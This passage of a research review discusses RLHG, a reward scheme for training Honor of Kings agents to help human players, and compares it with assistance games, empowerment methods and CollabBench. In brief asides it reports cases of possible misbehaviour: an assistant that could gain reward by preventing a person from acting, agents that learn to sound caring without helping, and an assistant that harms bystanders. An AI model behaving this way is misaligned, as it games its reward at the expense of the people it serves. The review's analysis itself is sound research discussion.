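The four goal measures follow the reward that RLHG learned from, so improvement on them mainly shows that the training worked and carried over from JueWu-SL to human players. The gaming experience rating is a more independent test because its question doesn't mention the goals, but the players who gave the ratings had also chosen the goals. An agent built around these 30 players' wishes might please others less, especially those who care more about winning or about earning their highlights without help.

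Leaving out HRE also limits what the tests with people can show. Its poor win rate was a practical reason to exclude it, and the simulated games do provide a comparison. But those games can't show how people would have rated HRE, which also improved results on all four goals. The human tests compare an agent trained to help with one trained only to win, so they support training agents to help people but don't show that people benefit from the human gain calculation in particular.

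No group played with human teammates either. The rating scale partly makes up for this, since a 3 meant the agents were close to human teammates and RLHG scored above 4 for gaming experience in both groups. But participants were comparing the agents with their memories of other matches, which could have been good ones with friends or bad ones with strangers. The tests also had only one human in each match, so they don't show what happens when two people on a team want the same monster.

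The tests included no beginners, although Gao and colleagues suggest that helpful agents could keep new players interested in the game. RLHG might help beginners, since it was trained only with a model of top-1% players and still helped top-30% players, whose rating for gaming experience rose by 1.61 points, compared with 1.16 for the stronger group. But beginners may not know what to do with an escort or a free buff, as a top-30% player with three years of experience does.

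## How the method compares with other ways to build agents that serve people

The researchers wrote four goals into RLHG's reward, so its agents don't have to find out what a player wants. In an assistance game, the agent has to infer the person's goal. Empowerment methods widen the person's options without specifying a goal, and mixed rewards add a score for how the partner feels.

### Inferring the goal

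In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. The assistant starts with a general idea of which goals are likely and has to infer the person's goal from what they do. A wrong guess lowers the shared reward, so the assistant has a reason to be careful while the goal is unclear.

Researchers had mostly tried this in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled it up to a building task based on the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

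Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, the family of algorithms that RLHG also uses. The assistant easily built houses when it knew the plan, but was no help at all when the plan was hidden. They attribute this to the noisy reward, which depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant stopped building.

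AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan ahead. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as removing the rest of the extra blocks after it had built the walls too high and the person broke one.

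RLHG has a similar noise problem, since the human's return includes points the human earns alone. But because its list of goals is fixed, it avoids the part of the problem that PPO failed to solve in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. This helped a little, but they warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from acting and then doing the work itself. RLHG's human reward doesn't create this incentive, because only the human's hero earns the points.

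*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes AssistanceZero as effective in practice, but notes that finding algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally is still an open problem. It proposes learning methods for one subclass, communication games.

### Widening the person's options

An assistant can also help without knowing the goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained agents to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens. The empowerment of a situation s is

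E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of actions the person could take and S′ is the situation at the end of it. I is their mutual information, which measures how much the choice of actions reveals about the outcome. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. Someone walled in on all sides can reach only one, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If an agent clears the way to eight positions, that person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

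The agent's reward is its ordinary reward plus a constant times the person's empowerment. HRE's objective has the same form, but uses the person's points instead of empowerment. The agent requires information about what the person can do, but not a list of goals.

Du and colleagues compared this method with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the agent could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in parentheses.

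| What the agent did | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inferred the goal from all possible positions | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
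| Knew the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the agent put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no further clue, and both were stuck. The empowerment agent never had this problem, but its help was slower. A short list of goals is therefore the best basis for help if the list is right, but a poor one otherwise. RLHG's four goals are such a list, although its agents pursue all four at once instead of guessing which one applies.

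The two approaches are compatible. Gao and colleagues mention empowerment as something a human reward could measure, so RLHG could in principle train agents on the gain in a player's empowerment. But players might not enjoy the result. A hero who can safely reach more of the map has more options, but a player who wants a triple kill may not care about most of them.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, later measured the influence people have when they act as they normally do, instead of the maximum influence they could have over all possible actions. This was easier to estimate, and it let them train assistants for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, increasing this "effective empowerment" raises the guaranteed minimum for people's average reward. The proof assumes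 that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The players in the Honor of Kings survey clearly favored some goals over others, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to fill in this predictable text and stop before the next decision. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each possible completion of code that someone has already written. The assistant learns to produce the longest completion whose probability is above a threshold, which was about 6% in the version they tested with people.

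Eighteen programmers tried Empower and an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (word fragments). Fourteen (78%) expected to enjoy using Empower more. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, and people accepted 8.1% of them. The untrained model made about 333, and people accepted 6.2%. The study was small and used only two programming problems, but it supports the idea that an assistant can be more helpful when it does less. RLHG's agents also hold back when they leave a monster to the human.

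Empowerment methods still need some model of people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and accounts for people's limited rationality, beliefs and social norms. It also considers how fairly an AI system distributes power among people. An agent using this measure needs a good model of what a player can realistically do, even though it doesn't need a list of the player's favorite goals.

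### Scoring the partner's feelings

RLHG measures feelings only after training, by asking real players for ratings. *CollabBench* (2026), from two Shanghai institutions and Tencent, includes feelings in the training reward. Its agents are language models that talk and act with a partner in two cooperative games, one about household tasks and one about cooking.

The partners are also language models, with personalities based on the Big Five, a set of traits that includes openness and anxiety-proneness. The researchers gave models low, medium or high levels of each trait, recorded how they played, and grouped similar behavior into player profiles. Another model then checked whether each profile's reasoning matched its personality and whether its actions matched its reasoning. Agents found it harder to cooperate with these varied partners than in the standard setting, needing 9.3% more steps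 in the household game and scoring 23.1% lower in the cooking game.

One part of the reward scores the whole game for efficiency, and the other scores each step for how well it suits the partner's personality. With an anxious partner, for example, a good step might both reassure them and suggest where to search. Training raised average game scores by 19.5% and affective scores, which cover helpfulness, trust and empathy, by 24.4% over the original model.

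The training system must know the partner's personality to compute this reward. The researchers wrote personality profiles for the simulated partners, but real players don't have them. The affective scores also come from interactions with simulated partners, so they don't show that people would feel better. An agent might learn to sound caring without being of much use. Real players liked RLHG's help, but its reward doesn't account for their feelings.

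### When help and success go together

CollabBench's agents improved on both measures, whereas RLHG's probably won less often than Wukong. A study with real people also suggests that good teamwork doesn't have to reduce performance. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, TALENTS, to adapt to its partner in a harder version of Overcooked, where orders expire and food can burn.

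TALENTS relies on identifying how its partner plays. From recorded games between agents, it learns to recognize several types of strategy, and it trains a response to each. With a new partner, it compares the person's actions with what each type would have done and uses the response for the type that matches best. It also keeps some weight on the other types so that it can switch later. When the researchers swapped in a different simulated partner halfway through a game, a version without this feature stuck with the type it had first picked and scored much worse.

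The researchers collected data from 119 participants, each of whom played with TALENTS and two comparison agents. Teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either comparison agent. Participants rated TALENTS higher for smooth teamwork and trust than an agent trained to respond well to a varied population of partners, but not significantly higher than the other comparison agent. The degrees of freedom in the printed statistics fit about 86 people for the scores and 64 for these ratings, so the ratings seem to come from little more than half the participants.

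In Overcooked, both cooks work toward the same team score, so understanding its partner better helps an agent with everything the study counts as success. In Honor of Kings, a player can want a highlight that doesn't help win the match. RLHG also starts from an agent already trained to win, so it has little room to win more. Tencent's earlier command-taking agents did improve both the win rate and the player's experience, but they chose commands by their value to the team. RLHG also rewards the agent for helping with goals that take it away from useful work elsewhere.

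### The same four goals for everyone

RLHG uses the same four goals, with the same weights, for every player. A player who cares only about winning gets a teammate that gives up some wins for highlights the player didn't ask for. The published results are group averages, so they can't show whether some players were worse off.

This is a fair criticism of the agent that Gao and colleagues tested, but it is less damaging to the method because the list is an input. A developer could replace it with other goals, or with a reward learned from players' feedback, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. A developer could also train the agent with many different weightings and give it the current one as an input, so that each player could choose. Gao and colleagues built only a simple form of this control, the gate and threshold that determine when the agent helps.

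### Better statistics without better play

A player may learn nothing from easy kills that teammates set up, and the thrill may wear off once the player notices the help. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may lead them to undermine people's long-term empowerment. RLHG doesn't train on ratings, so its agents can't gain by flattering players, but its reward counts events within one match and doesn't measure what the player can do a month later.

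RLHG can be defended on the grounds that people play games for fun and are entitled to enjoy an easy kill, and that the human still has to play. Du and colleagues contrast a robot that carries a person down a blocked hallway with one that moves the obstacles so the person can walk. RLHG's reward favors the second kind of help, since the agent's own kills don't count as the human's. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues instead count it as success when the person has less to do, which suits a chore but would frustrate a player who wants highlights.

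This reply works for enjoyment but not for skill. A follow-up could have one group of players practice with RLHG and another with Wukong for several weeks, then compare how well the two groups play with ordinary human teammates. Asking the players about their enjoyment again at the end would show whether it lasts.

### The choice of comparison agent

Human gain measures how much an agent helps relative to Wukong, which players rated poorly as a teammate. Suppose a player could expect 4.0 points with Wukong and 4.8 with a considerate human. If the player gets 4.6 with another agent, that agent would count as helpful compared with Wukong (a gain of +0.6) but harmful compared with the human (−0.2).

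Other measures of help and harm also rely on a comparison, because any claim that an agent made someone better or worse off needs an alternative to compare it with. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an assistant reduces a bystander's empowerment by comparing the assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

Wukong is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to retrain it. The choice of comparison matters less for training than it seems, because the primitive value does not change the expected gradient under the published formulas. Both groups of players also rated their experience with RLHG above the level set for human teammates, which provides a second standard. The objection mainly limits what a positive gain can prove. Such a gain shows that an agent is better for the player than Wukong,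 which is a low bar.

### A human who never learns to rely on the agent

During training, JueWu-SL follows the same policy however much the agents help, but real people adapt. A player who has learned to expect an escort may start riskier fights, and then die when none comes. The threshold that switches off help when the team is in trouble could make this worse.

Yang and colleagues also hold their simulated people fixed, and they acknowledge that real humans may adapt. Laidlaw and colleagues moved toward a more realistic model by recording five people building houses, both alone and with an experienced player as their assistant. A model trained only on the assisted games was slightly better at predicting people's actions with an assistant than one trained only on the solo games. This suggests that people behave a little differently when they have help, though the recordings covered only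 18 games.

RLHG's agent can respond if a player becomes bolder during a match, because its LSTM module summarizes the human's recent play. RLHG also improved results for real players, whose behavior was free to change. But they each played only about ten matches with it, so they had little chance to form a habit of relying on it. A better test would give players the same helpful agent for weeks, record how their play changes, and retrain the human model on those matches.

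This is the most serious of the four objections, because changing the list of goals or the comparison agent wouldn't address it. The agent has to learn from people who have had time to get used to it.

### Harmful goals and other people

Gao and colleagues warn that human goals can be harmful, and that agents optimized for them could harm society. They call for regulation and scrutiny during development. They also recommend that anyone who releases a pretrained agent restrict how others can fine-tune it, for example by requiring training that improves human safety. The method itself has no safeguard against harmful goals, since it trains the agent to increase whatever the human reward is based on.

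An agent pursuing a harmless goal can also leave other people worse off. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, an assistant that moved boxes to help one person reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so better objectives can reduce the harm. RLHG's human reward includes only one player. If a team had two humans and the agent escorted that player, the reward would not reflect the effect on the other, who would be left alone.

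### AI teammates in released games

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their AI was already being used in games, but didn't name a product. Since then, game companies have started offering AI teammates to players.

Tencent's mobile shooter Peacekeeper Elite has AI teammates with the looks and voices of celebrities and professional players. They follow tactical commands, offer emotional support, and remember a player's fighting habits between matches, according to *Is AI Game Companionship a False Need?*, a July article in Chinese (TMTPost, 2026). The game also has an AI dog that can stand guard, carry supplies and rescue teammates on voice command.

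On June 17, 2026, the South Korean company Krafton opened a two-week test of PUBG Ally in its shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds. Players teamed up with an AI character called Ella and talked to her while moving, collecting supplies and planning. In *PUBG Opens Test of "PUBG Ally" AI Partner*, yam News (2026) carried Krafton's announcement that a small language model running on the player's device interprets speech and the state of the game. On the day the test began, Allan (2026) reported in *I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce* that many players were skeptical. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim was scheduled to discuss lessons from the live release in a November talk at the AI and Games Conference, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026).

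These descriptions of the products don't mention RLHG. They emphasize conversation, memory and obedience to commands, which RLHG's agents lack. But the products face some of the same problems. TMTPost warns that if AI teammates misread a player's intentions, they may block the player's path or take their monsters, much as Wukong did in the tests.

Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 also address reliance on AI companions. TMTPost reports that providers of humanlike AI services may not make emotional dependence a goal and must remind people of the time after two hours of continuous use.
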